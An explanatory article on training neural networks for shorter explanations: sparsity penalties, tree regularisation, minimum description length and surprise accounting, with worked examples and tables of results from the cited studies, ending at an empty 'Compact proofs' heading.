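# Training neural networks for sparser circuits and shorter explanations, and what it costs in performance

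## Circuits, explanation length and sparsity penalties

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. People choose a network's task, data and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters, and researchers then have to work out what those parameters compute. Most researchers study networks produced by ordinary training, while a smaller line of work changes the training itself. Many different internal structures can do the same task about equally well, and some are far more tangled than others. If researchers can make training favour the less tangled ones, the explanations should be shorter. Doing this usually reduces performance somewhat. It also requires a numerical measure of how tangled a network is, and a network can score well on that measure without being any easier for a person to understand.

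### Inside a language model

A *weight* is a number that determines how strongly one unit of the network feeds into another. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An *activation* is the value a unit takes on one input, such as a text or picture, so it changes from input to input. The basic unit is the *neuron*, which multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In an ordinary, or *dense*, network almost every weight is nonzero, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports thousands of connections per neuron.

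Training works by *gradient descent*. A formula called the *loss* measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The computer works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A language model's loss is usually its average error in predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Researchers call this the pretraining loss, and a lower value means a more capable model.

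Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, for each token in the text. Each slot in the list is a *channel*. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore write the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It scores each earlier token by how well a "key" computed at that token matches a "query" computed at the current one, then adds a blend of values from the high-scoring tokens to the current token's stream. Neurons sit in separate blocks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), that process one token at a time.

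### Circuits and superposition

A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, represented as nodes joined by edges. Researchers define nodes differently, and some treat a whole attention head as one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models with almost all weights at zero and use much smaller nodes. Each neuron or channel is a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. By this definition, the simplest MLP circuit has 3 nodes (a neuron, a channel feeding it and a channel receiving its output) and 2 edges. The search for circuits assumes that a sparse subset of the network runs an algorithm simpler than the network as a whole, an assumption stated explicitly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

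In dense networks the search often stalls because a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one concept. A widely held explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several shared units. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so the concepts can share the space with some interference.

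Explanations get longer when concepts share neurons. Suppose concept A should switch on concept B in the next layer. If each has its own neuron, one edge carries the link and one line describes it. If A occupies three neurons and B occupies three others, the link can run through nine edges, and because the same neurons serve other concepts, each edge also carries parts of unrelated links. Anyone describing the behaviour has to list nine weights, separate their role in this link from their role in the others, and account for whatever cancels the interference.

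Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature, so at least some of them may have another cause. A popular response to polysemanticity is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that takes a finished model's activations and re-expresses each one as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Those features are often closer to monosemantic than the neurons are, but the model's own neurons remain as polysemantic as before. Some neurons are readable, however, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do.

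### Preferring the shorter explanation

Training for sparsity tries to keep a network's circuits from becoming tangled in the first place. The basic proposal is to prefer, among networks that perform equally well, the one with the shortest explanation. *Explanation length* is how much one must write down to account for a behaviour, and different studies measure it in edges, decision-tree steps, bits or proof steps.

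Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) formalise a closely related idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They choose the shortest explanation, measured in bits, among those that are *faithful*, meaning that they match what the network actually computes. They keep the network's behaviour fixed and look for a better way to divide the network into parts, whereas training for sparsity produces a different network. Both approaches rest on the idea that compression and comprehension go together, since a good explanation shortens the record of what happened by exploiting its regularities. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies this idea to interpretability.

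Two networks hardly ever perform exactly equally well, of course, so a researcher has to decide how much performance a shorter explanation is worth. One can write the decision as a penalty:

minimise loss + λ × complexity

or as a limit:

minimise complexity, subject to loss ≤ a chosen value

In the penalty form, λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each unit of complexity removed, so λ = 0.01 allows up to 0.01 per unit. Training trades loss for simplicity as long as that rate is favourable, and the formula does not fix the final loss in advance. The limit form reduces complexity until the loss reaches a set limit, then stops, however little the next simplification would add to the loss. Gao and colleagues reverse the limit form by fixing the number of nonzero weights and minimising the loss.

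Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that the limit form and the penalty form are not equivalent for neural networks. In a small example of theirs, a network has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2, its loss is cos x and its complexity is sin x, so raising x lowers the loss and raises the complexity. If a loss of 0.6 is acceptable, the limit form finds the setting where loss is 0.6 and complexity is 0.8. The penalty form cannot find this setting with any λ. Its minimum is at loss 0 and complexity 1 when λ is below 1, and at loss 1 and complexity 0 when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the two tie. This happens because the curve of loss against complexity bulges away from the origin, and finding the curve's shape for a real network requires more or less solving the problem first.

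Even when a suitable λ exists, finding it is laborious. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to reach 50% sparsity, and finding the right coefficient took seven training runs. They do not object to using penalties for soft preferences, which probably include many of the goals of interpretability training, since nobody has a required level of simplicity in mind. A limit on lost performance is a more natural candidate for a hard requirement, and one method for making attention sparse after pretraining holds the loss at such a limit.

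### Counting nonzero weights

Either form needs a measure of complexity. Three are common for weights. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L2 is the sum of their squares (some texts take the square root). For a network with the three weights 3, 0.1 and 0, L0 is 2, L1 is 3.1 and L2 is 9.01.

An L2 penalty pushes on each weight in proportion to its size, so the push fades as the weight nears zero, leaving many small weights rather than a few nonzero ones. An L1 penalty pushes equally hard at every size, so it drives weights to exactly zero but also shrinks the large ones required for the task. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* that an L0 penalty causes no such shrinkage, because every nonzero weight adds the same amount to the penalty, whatever its value. If the explanation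 will be a list of edges, L0 is the quantity one wants to reduce.

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. Changing a weight from 3 to 2.9, or from 0.1 to 0.09, leaves L0 unchanged, because L0 drops only when a weight reaches zero, and then abruptly. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at these jumps, where it is undefined, so it can't be used to choose which weights to remove. Testing every possibility is also impractical, since a network with n weights has 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent weights.

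The simplest way around this is to substitute L1, but L1 causes shrinkage and can also be lowered without making the network any simpler. Barez and colleagues explain how this happens in sparse autoencoders. Halving every activation and doubling the weights that come after it halves the L1 penalty but leaves the output and the number of active features unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix the size of the later weights.

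Louizos and colleagues stay closer to L0 by multiplying each weight by a random gate. To set each gate, they draw a number s from a smooth distribution and clip it to between 0 and 1, so any draw below zero closes the gate completely. The probability that the gate is open, 1 − P(s ≤ 0), changes smoothly as training shifts the distribution. The sum of these probabilities over all the weights is the expected L0, which gradient descent can reduce. Gao and colleagues instead set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step.

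### A description in bits

A sparse network and a dense one can be compared by the number of bits needed to describe each. For example, a dense network with 1,000,000 weights stored at 8 bits each takes 8 million bits to describe in full.

If a network of the same size has only 1,000 nonzero weights, a description has to give their positions and values. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so listing 1,000 positions takes about 20,000 bits. The order of the list is irrelevant, and dropping it saves roughly 8,500 bits. The positions therefore need about 11,400 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 things from 1,000,000. At 8 bits each, the values add 8,000 bits. The total is about 19,400 bits, a little over 400 times shorter than the dense description, and more than half of it specifies where the connections are.

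A short list of weights can still be hard to understand. The 1,000 weights might all run through a handful of polysemantic neurons, or carry out a rule that fits no human concept, and the description would still be 19,400 bits long. The bit count can also rise while circuits shrink. Widening the network to 10 million weights while keeping 1,000 of them nonzero increases the bits needed for the positions from 11,400 to about 14,700, yet Gao and colleagues find that enlarging a model at constant L0 makes the circuits for their tasks smaller. Gauderis and colleagues concede that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and capacity for computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

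### Pruning, ablation and the capability–interpretability plot

Even a sparse network contains far more than is needed to explain one behaviour. Researchers reduce it by *pruning*, which means deleting the nodes or weights that the task doesn't require. Gao and colleagues set a target loss for each task and search for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches it. The size they report therefore depends on the target and on the quality of the search, which they say leaves in a few nodes that contribute almost nothing.

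Deleting a node means fixing its activation at a constant, which is called *ablation*. Zero ablation fixes it at zero, and mean ablation fixes it at its average over a large body of data. The choice matters most for nodes that are never near zero. For example, a neuron whose activation is close to 5 on every input carries almost no information, but later neurons may depend on the constant 5. If they do, zero ablation badly damages the output and makes the neuron look essential. Mean ablation removes only the variation. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, holding an attention query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while zeroing the query raised it by 0.000147, more than five times as much.

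Mean ablation has its own weakness, because it can set a neuron to a value it never normally takes. A neuron that is always either 0 or 10, for example, might average 5. A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one that the node took on some other input. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. They argue that unusual average values should hurt performance far more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make the circuits look better than they are. This argument seems reasonable, but it is not proof. They also run the ablation in reverse, deleting only the circuit and checking that the task then fails, to test whether the circuit is necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

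A capability–interpretability plot shows models' performance against the size of their circuits. In Gao and colleagues' version, each dot is one model. The horizontal axis is pretraining loss, and the vertical axis is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the model's pruned circuits across 20 small tasks. Lower is better on both axes, so better models are closer to the bottom left. The geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the average. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, compared with an arithmetic mean of 505.

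The *frontier* is the lower-left boundary of the dots, the best interpretability score reachable at each level of capability. Setting more weights to zero in a model of constant total size moves its dot along the frontier, down and to the right, towards smaller circuits and higher loss. Enlarging the model can shift the frontier itself towards the lower left. A fair comparison of two training methods holds the loss fixed, and the method with the lower dot then has the smaller circuits at equal capability. However, the vertical axis counts edges, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. They spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and the plot does not show this time.

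## Penalising the size of a decision tree that imitates the network

A penalty on weights shortens an explanation only indirectly, since a few small weights can still add up to a rule nobody can follow. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) describes an early alternative, *tree regularisation*, which penalises the explanation itself. It trains a network to do its task while keeping its answers predictable by a small decision tree. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 25, with an answer at the end of each branch. The goal is a model that a person can simulate, which means working from input to prediction by hand in a reasonable time.

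### Turning a tree into a penalty

The computer first runs the network on a set of training inputs and rounds each output to yes or no. It then fits a decision tree to the network's answers instead of the correct ones, so the tree copies the network's mistakes too. Pruning then removes branches that do not improve the tree's predictions on separate data.

Next, the computer calculates the average number of questions needed to reach an answer across the inputs. If 80% of patients need one question and the other 20% need five, the average path length is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Wu and colleagues prefer this to the total number of questions in the tree, because the total would penalise a tree that needs few questions for most patients and long branches only for a few outliers.

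The average cannot go straight into the loss, because it changes only in jumps, as the number of nonzero weights does. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length. Its input is the complete list of the first network's weights, and its output is a single number. For training examples, they record the first network's weights as training proceeds, fit a tree each time and note the true path length. They add examples from randomly drawn weights and from separate training runs. The second network learns to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the true length. Its estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimise

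prediction loss + λ × estimated path length

The estimate is reliable only for weights similar to those in its examples, and the first network's weights keep changing during training. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain the estimator every 25 epochs (passes through the training data), using recent examples. A larger estimator, with 100 hidden units instead of 25, did worse because it was extremely accurate for a short while and then deteriorated. Retraining also accounts for most of the extra computing time. On a speech task, an epoch that includes retraining takes 3,977 seconds, against 2,116 for a network with an ordinary L2 penalty, but the average is only 2,191 because retraining happens once every 25 epochs. The path lengths in the results are measured on real trees, so errors in the estimator cannot make them look better than they are.

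### Toy tasks

In the first test, the network had to separate points on either side of a parabola, with some labels near the curve deliberately wrong. When L1 and L2 penalties were strong enough to give a short tree, they flattened the network's boundary into a straight line, and accuracy was poor. The tree penalty produced a stepped boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, which predicted better at path lengths up to 5. Part of this advantage is built into the measure. Each question in the tree concerns one input, so the tree's own boundaries are horizontal and vertical, and the measure favours any network whose boundary has that shape.

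The second test uses 100 artificial sequences of 50 steps. Each step has 14 yes-or-no inputs, seven of which are noise. The correct answer is yes only when the hidden process behind the data is in its first state and the first input is on. The network is a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Wu and colleagues score it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

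Without the tree penalty, a 20-unit GRU had an AUC of 0.934, and its tree needed 37 questions on average. A penalty of λ = 7,000 cut this to 22 and slightly raised the AUC, to 0.944. At λ = 9,000 the tree needed 9 questions and the AUC was 0.906, and at λ = 10,000 it needed 3 and the AUC fell to 0.828. When networks were trained with L1 or L2 penalties instead, their trees needed more than 25 questions at an AUC of about 0.9. Under a strong tree penalty, the tree shrank to three questions that match the true rule. Seven of ten training runs with a strong penalty gave trees of identical structure, whereas the trees varied widely from run to run under a weak one.

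### Medical records and speech

The real data come from three sources. The first covers 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 measurements an hour and five outcomes to predict, including death and the need for mechanical ventilation. The second covers 53,236 people with HIV and 15 outcomes. The third is a set of English speech recordings in which the network identifies stop consonants such as "b" and "g". When the decision paths are equally short, tree-penalised networks score higher than L1- and L2-penalised ones, by 0.05 to 0.1 AUC on sepsis and speech and by 0.03 to 0.15 on predicting a dangerously low immune-cell count in HIV.

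The table gives some of Wu and colleagues' results for speech and ventilation. In the ventilation rows, the number of questions is the total for all five sepsis outcomes.

| Task | Model | AUC | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 75-unit GRU, no tree penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Speech | 75-unit GRU, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Speech | 75-unit GRU, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Speech | 75-unit GRU, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
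| Speech | 75-unit GRU, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| Speech | 75-unit GRU, λ = 7,000 | 0.509 | 9.0 |
| Speech | 5-unit GRU, no tree penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| Speech | Decision tree fitted to the data | 0.867 | 59.2 |
| Speech | Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| Ventilation | 100-unit GRU, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Ventilation | 100-unit GRU, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Ventilation | 100-unit GRU, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
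| Ventilation | 100-unit GRU, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| Ventilation | 5-unit GRU, no tree penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |
| Ventilation | Decision tree fitted to the data | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| Ventilation | Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |

On the speech task, shortening the tree's paths by 40 questions lowered AUC by about 0.06, and shortening them by six more lowered it by another 0.15. Wu and colleagues regard paths of up to 25 questions as short enough to follow by hand, and keeping to that limit on this task gives an AUC of about 0.86.

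Training a smaller network sometimes works better than the penalty. On ventilation, a five-unit GRU with no tree penalty needs fewer questions than the 100-unit GRU at λ = 2,000 and predicts better. On speech, however, even a one-unit GRU needs 43 questions, while the penalised network gets down to 28 and still scores 0.900. The penalty also looks useful on HIV, where the 100-unit network at λ = 300 predicted death with an AUC of 0.818, against 0.681 for a five-unit network with a slightly longer total path.

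These are single figures without error bars, and the size of the sepsis test set is uncertain. Wu and colleagues list 294 test patients, which leaves 2,653 unaccounted for. The true number is probably 2,947, which would account for every patient.

### Where the tree and the network disagree

*Fidelity* is the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer. It ranged from 0.81 for deaths in hospital to 0.93 for several other outcomes, so the two disagreed in 7% to 19% of cases. The disagreement is partly deliberate. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) regard perfect agreement as undesirable in a sense, because they want the network to use its extra flexibility on cases that a small tree handles badly. The tree and the network are equally accurate on the cases where they agree, so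 any advantage the network has must come from cases that the tree does not explain.

The evidence that the trees help people comes from specialists' comments, and no experiment timed readers or scored their understanding. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because its questions all concern breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital surprised him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, which is the kind of use Wu and colleagues intended. However, fidelity was lowest for deaths in hospital (measured on a somewhat smaller network), so some of the odd predictions may come from the tree rather than the network.

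### A separate tree for each region

A single small tree may be unable to imitate an accurate network. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions chosen in advance, such as surgical and medical patients, and fits a separate tree to each.

Penalising the sum of all the regions' path lengths works badly because training can lower the sum by reducing an easy region to a single constant answer while a hard one stays complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoids this, but training took about 900 epochs, nine times longer than with other penalties, because two regions alternately grew and shrank. The final version prevents this alternation by penalising the few most complicated regions together.

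On an artificial task with five regions, the network without a penalty was 83% accurate, and imitating it took 17.9 questions on average. The original single-tree penalty gave 85% and 6.3 questions, and the final regional version gave 93% and 8.2. The regional version also gave the best test scores on four public datasets, on bank marketing, telescope signals, income and wine. A clustering algorithm chose the regions for those datasets, although Wu and colleagues call it essential that regions match categories people understand. The medical experiments met this requirement better, with regions based on the severity of organ failure, the hospital unit or the strength of the immune system. An HIV specialist preferred a tree from the regional method to one fitted directly to the same patients' data, because it contained more of the virus's genetic information. Average fidelity was about 0.89,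 similar to before.

The later work is less favourable to the original method than the first paper. Wu and colleagues report that the estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often reached different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". On the public datasets, strengthening the single-tree penalty soon made the network give the same answer for every example. One cause of the instability was that the tree-fitting software considered a random selection of input features at each split, so the same network could get trees of different sizes on different runs. Fixing the random seed cut the estimator's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024, and adding more training examples also helped. A fixed seed makes the measurement repeatable, but path length still depends on the tree-fitting procedure as well as the network.

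### Barnett's general definition of transparency

Matthew Barnett builds a broader proposal on this method in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay about AI alignment. He begins with an objection to simulation by hand as a definition. If a person has to be able to reproduce a system's decisions in a reasonable time, no system that outperforms people can qualify. That would exclude Monte Carlo tree search, a well-understood procedure that picks moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations. (A commenter replies that training could in principle discover a very simple rule that no one had thought of, and such a system would be both superhuman and easy to simulate.)

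Barnett proposes a looser test, in which a person studies the system for a few hours and then has to operate it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search passes, but a large table of weights fails because nobody could remember it. To train networks towards passing, he suggests choosing an algorithm that people already understand and penalising networks that it can't approximate well. Tree regularisation takes this approach, using a decision tree as the algorithm.

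Barnett does not offer tree regularisation itself as a safety strategy. It helps people follow individual decisions, but he thinks safety requires knowing that a system is not following some harmful policy. One commenter asks what happens if the system goes wrong in the 10% to 15% of cases where the tree and network disagree, and Barnett replies that he does not have a good answer ready. Another argues that a task such as image classification will always need a large tree, which nobody could reproduce from memory either. Another objection is that if the tree is good enough to explain the network, one might as well use the tree.

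The first and third objections are hard to answer together. A tree that agrees almost perfectly with the network makes the network unnecessary, while one that agrees less often can't explain the cases where they differ, which are the reason to keep the network. Wu and colleagues show that their networks outperform decision trees fitted directly to the data, but those are different trees from the ones that imitate the networks. The best practical reply is probably that a hospital could run both models on every patient, rely on the tree's explanation where they agree, and send the disagreements to a doctor.

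Another approach is to make the model itself a tree, so that no imitation is needed. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) uses trees that combine the answers of many branches, and adds a penalty that concentrates each prediction on a few of them. On small colour photographs, a measure of this concentration rose from 0.10 to 0.85 in one model. The three penalised trees classified 61% to 66% of the photographs correctly, far below ordinary image networks. Each question in these trees also combines many inputs, so a single step is harder to read than in Wu and colleagues' trees.

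Penalties on *input gradients* use a much simpler kind of explanation, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), penalises large gradients on inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. In one experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit has a grey patch in a corner whose shade reveals the digit, but in the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising its sensitivity to the patches restored test accuracy to about 96%, the level a network reaches when there are no patches. The penalty therefore changes which evidence the network uses, but a gradient describes behaviour only close to one input, and it is hard to read when the inputs are individual pixels.

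### Imitating outputs and describing a mechanism

Tree regularisation gives no direct reason to expect simpler circuits, because the tree depends on the weights only through the network's yes-or-no answers. Two networks that always give the same answers get the same tree, even if one computes them with ten edges and the other with thousands of polysemantic neurons. The penalty can push training towards a simpler function, but not towards a simpler way of computing the same function. The same is true of input gradients, which depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Simpler functions may often have simpler circuits, but none of these experiments examined the networks' internals to check.

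A tree that imitates the network well may be enough for a doctor auditing routine predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that the network contains no unwanted rule. In the medical experiments, every branch of the tree had to cover at least 1,000 examples, so a rule that applied to only a hundred could not get its own branch. Omitting that rule would also barely lower the tree's fidelity to the network.

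A network can also score well because part of its computation isn't counted. Wu and colleagues combine a GRU with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigns each step of a sequence to one of several states, and fit the tree only to the GRU's contribution. On speech, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.913 with a path length of zero, so the hidden Markov model made all the predictions by itself. When Wu and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model with the same number of states alone and fitted a tree to its predictions, the tree needed 58 questions. They leave the hidden Markov model out of the count because people can inspect its states. This is reasonable, but it means the zero can't be compared with the other path lengths.

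Trees also describe some simple functions badly. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. The speech version has only 27 parameters, yet its imitating tree needs 23.5 questions, because a tree that asks about one input at a time can only approximate a weighted sum in many small steps. The 23,100-parameter GRU at λ = 800 needs 22.7, so it counts as simpler by path length. Path length can also understate a tree's size. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of these ten switches are on" fits in one sentence, but a tree has to ask about every switch on every path and ends in 1,024 branches. Its average path length is still only 10. A count of the bits needed to write down the whole tree would at least reflect the 1,024 branches.

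## Measuring explanations in bits and in proof steps

Path length only makes sense for a decision tree, but bits can measure almost anything, including a network, a dataset or an argument about why the network works. *Minimum description length* (MDL) is a way of choosing between models by adding two such counts. It favours the network with the lowest value of

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network (H stands for hypothesis), and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the training data to someone who already has the network.

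The data count is the ordinary loss measured in bits. If a network gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2, recording that symbol takes one bit, and if it gives 1/8, three bits. Adding |H| to the data count therefore penalizes complexity without a λ to choose, because both terms are in bits. The balance between them still depends on the amount of data, since doubling the dataset roughly doubles the data count and leaves |H| unchanged.

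### Training networks to have short descriptions

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, apply this objective to small recurrent networks, the family that includes the GRU. They argue that sparsity is not enough, because one weight can hold a lot of information. In principle, a network could store a whole text in the digits of a single weight, and L0 would still count it as one weight. L1 and L2 can miss this too, since the weight may be tiny.

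Their code for |H| records the number of units, each unit's type, bias and activation function, and every connection with its weight. It represents each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes more, although it is smaller, because its fraction is 1117/50,000.

The networks predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. A string in aⁿbⁿ is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so the network has to count. aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds the same number of c's and needs two counters. Dyck-1 consists of correctly matched parentheses. Dyck-2 adds square brackets, so the network also has to track whether the last unclosed bracket is round or square. The other two languages are nested sums, such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

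For each language, Abudy and colleagues start the search with a "golden" network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. This separates problems with the objective from problems with the search: if training under some penalty replaces this network with a worse one, the cause is the penalty. They then test the selected network on every string up to a length limit, weighting each string by its probability. The table gives the percentage by which the network's test loss exceeded the best possible.

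| Language | Golden network (bits) | MDL network (bits) | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

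Under the other objectives, the networks grew larger and fitted chance patterns in the training sample. On Dyck-1, the network selected with L2 took 1,140 bits to describe, ten times as many as the golden network. Of the 18 networks selected with L1, L2 or no penalty, 16 gave zero probability to a symbol that could occur. One of the six MDL networks, the one for toy English, did too. Such zeros make the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced them with a tiny probability to calculate the figures above.

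On Dyck-2, MDL selected an approximate network over the perfect "golden" one, contrary to Abudy and colleagues' conclusion that it selects perfect solutions over approximations. The golden network took 579 bits and the training data 2,121.5, for a total of 2,700.5. The selected network took 327 and the data 2,130.3, for a total of 2,457.3. The selected network saved 252 bits and added only about 9 to the data, so the objective worked as designed. The 2% test gap corresponds to about 42 bits on a dataset of this size, so with roughly six times as much data the golden network should have the lower total.

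Much of the difference between the objectives came from letting the networks grow. When the search could change only weights and biases, every method stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. On Dyck-1, MDL was 0.1% above the optimum and the other methods were 1.1% to 1.3% above it.

Like L0, |H| changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 changes its fraction from 1/10 to 1001/10,000, which takes far more bits. Abudy and colleagues therefore use a *genetic algorithm*. It keeps a population of networks, makes random changes such as adding a unit, removing a connection or altering a weight, then scores the results and favours the better ones. Groups of networks, called islands, evolve independently and occasionally exchange members.

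Relying on a genetic algorithm limits the method to small networks. Gradient descent computes a useful direction for every weight at once, whereas a genetic algorithm has to test a change to determine whether it helps. That is practical for a network of a few hundred bits, but a language model has billions of weights, and nearly all random changes to it would be useless. Even at small scale, an earlier MDL study failed on Dyck-2 because of the limits of its search. Starting from golden networks avoids that difficulty, so these results are better evidence that MDL can keep or shorten a good solution than that it can find one.

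Abudy and colleagues could use gradient descent only to test the objectives other than MDL. On three languages, training with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty again moved the weights away from the golden solution and raised the test loss. Lan, Chemla and Katzir had already studied aⁿbⁿ with another kind of recurrent network in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). The correct solution was an optimum under MDL but not under the usual objectives, even with L1 or L2.

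For transformers, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some description-length objectives achieve the best possible compression of any dataset, up to an added constant, as the resource limits grow. It also warns that such objectives may be hard to optimise. A network described in 139 bits leaves little to explain, but both this theory and the experiments concern compression and generalisation, and neither tests whether a person can explain the shorter network more easily.

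### Surprise accounting

MDL counts the bits in a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, counts the bits in an explanation of a network that already exists. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

A good explanation makes the sum of two quantities small. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which is roughly the number of free choices in it, or how many separate things had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit. The second is the surprise given the explanation, which measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks if we accept the explanation.

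ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC compares four explanations of this fact.

| What the explanation mentions | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
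|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so each output then takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

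The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. This saves 15.08 bits, so the total falls by only 0.08 bits.

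In the last pattern, every AND in the top half has an OR in the same place in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are seven pairs, so noting the pattern takes seven bits. This pattern and the NOT gates make the bottom half the exact negation of the top, so one half must be TRUE whenever the other is FALSE, and no surprise remains. ARC built the circuit by generating the top half at random and negating a copy, so it expects no shorter explanation to exist.

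Surprise could be awkward to minimise in small steps. Suppose a search finds only the NOT pattern in the first layer. Including that pattern adds eight bits and saves none, because unknown NOT gates in later layers could turn the disagreement into agreement. The total rises to 115.25 bits before further patterns can bring it down to 23.

The counts also depend on background assumptions. The OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the two possibilities and equally likely. ARC has no general rule for choosing these assumptions, and there are many more possible choices for a trained network than for a circuit of logic gates.

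In the same example, given the 256 inputs and their outputs as data, MDL would replace the circuit with a much simpler one that always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting has to explain the circuit as it is. It also allows for behaviour with no short explanation, such as a network's recall of a memorised list of facts. A lookup table is then an acceptable explanation, provided that no other has a lower total.

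### Compact proofs

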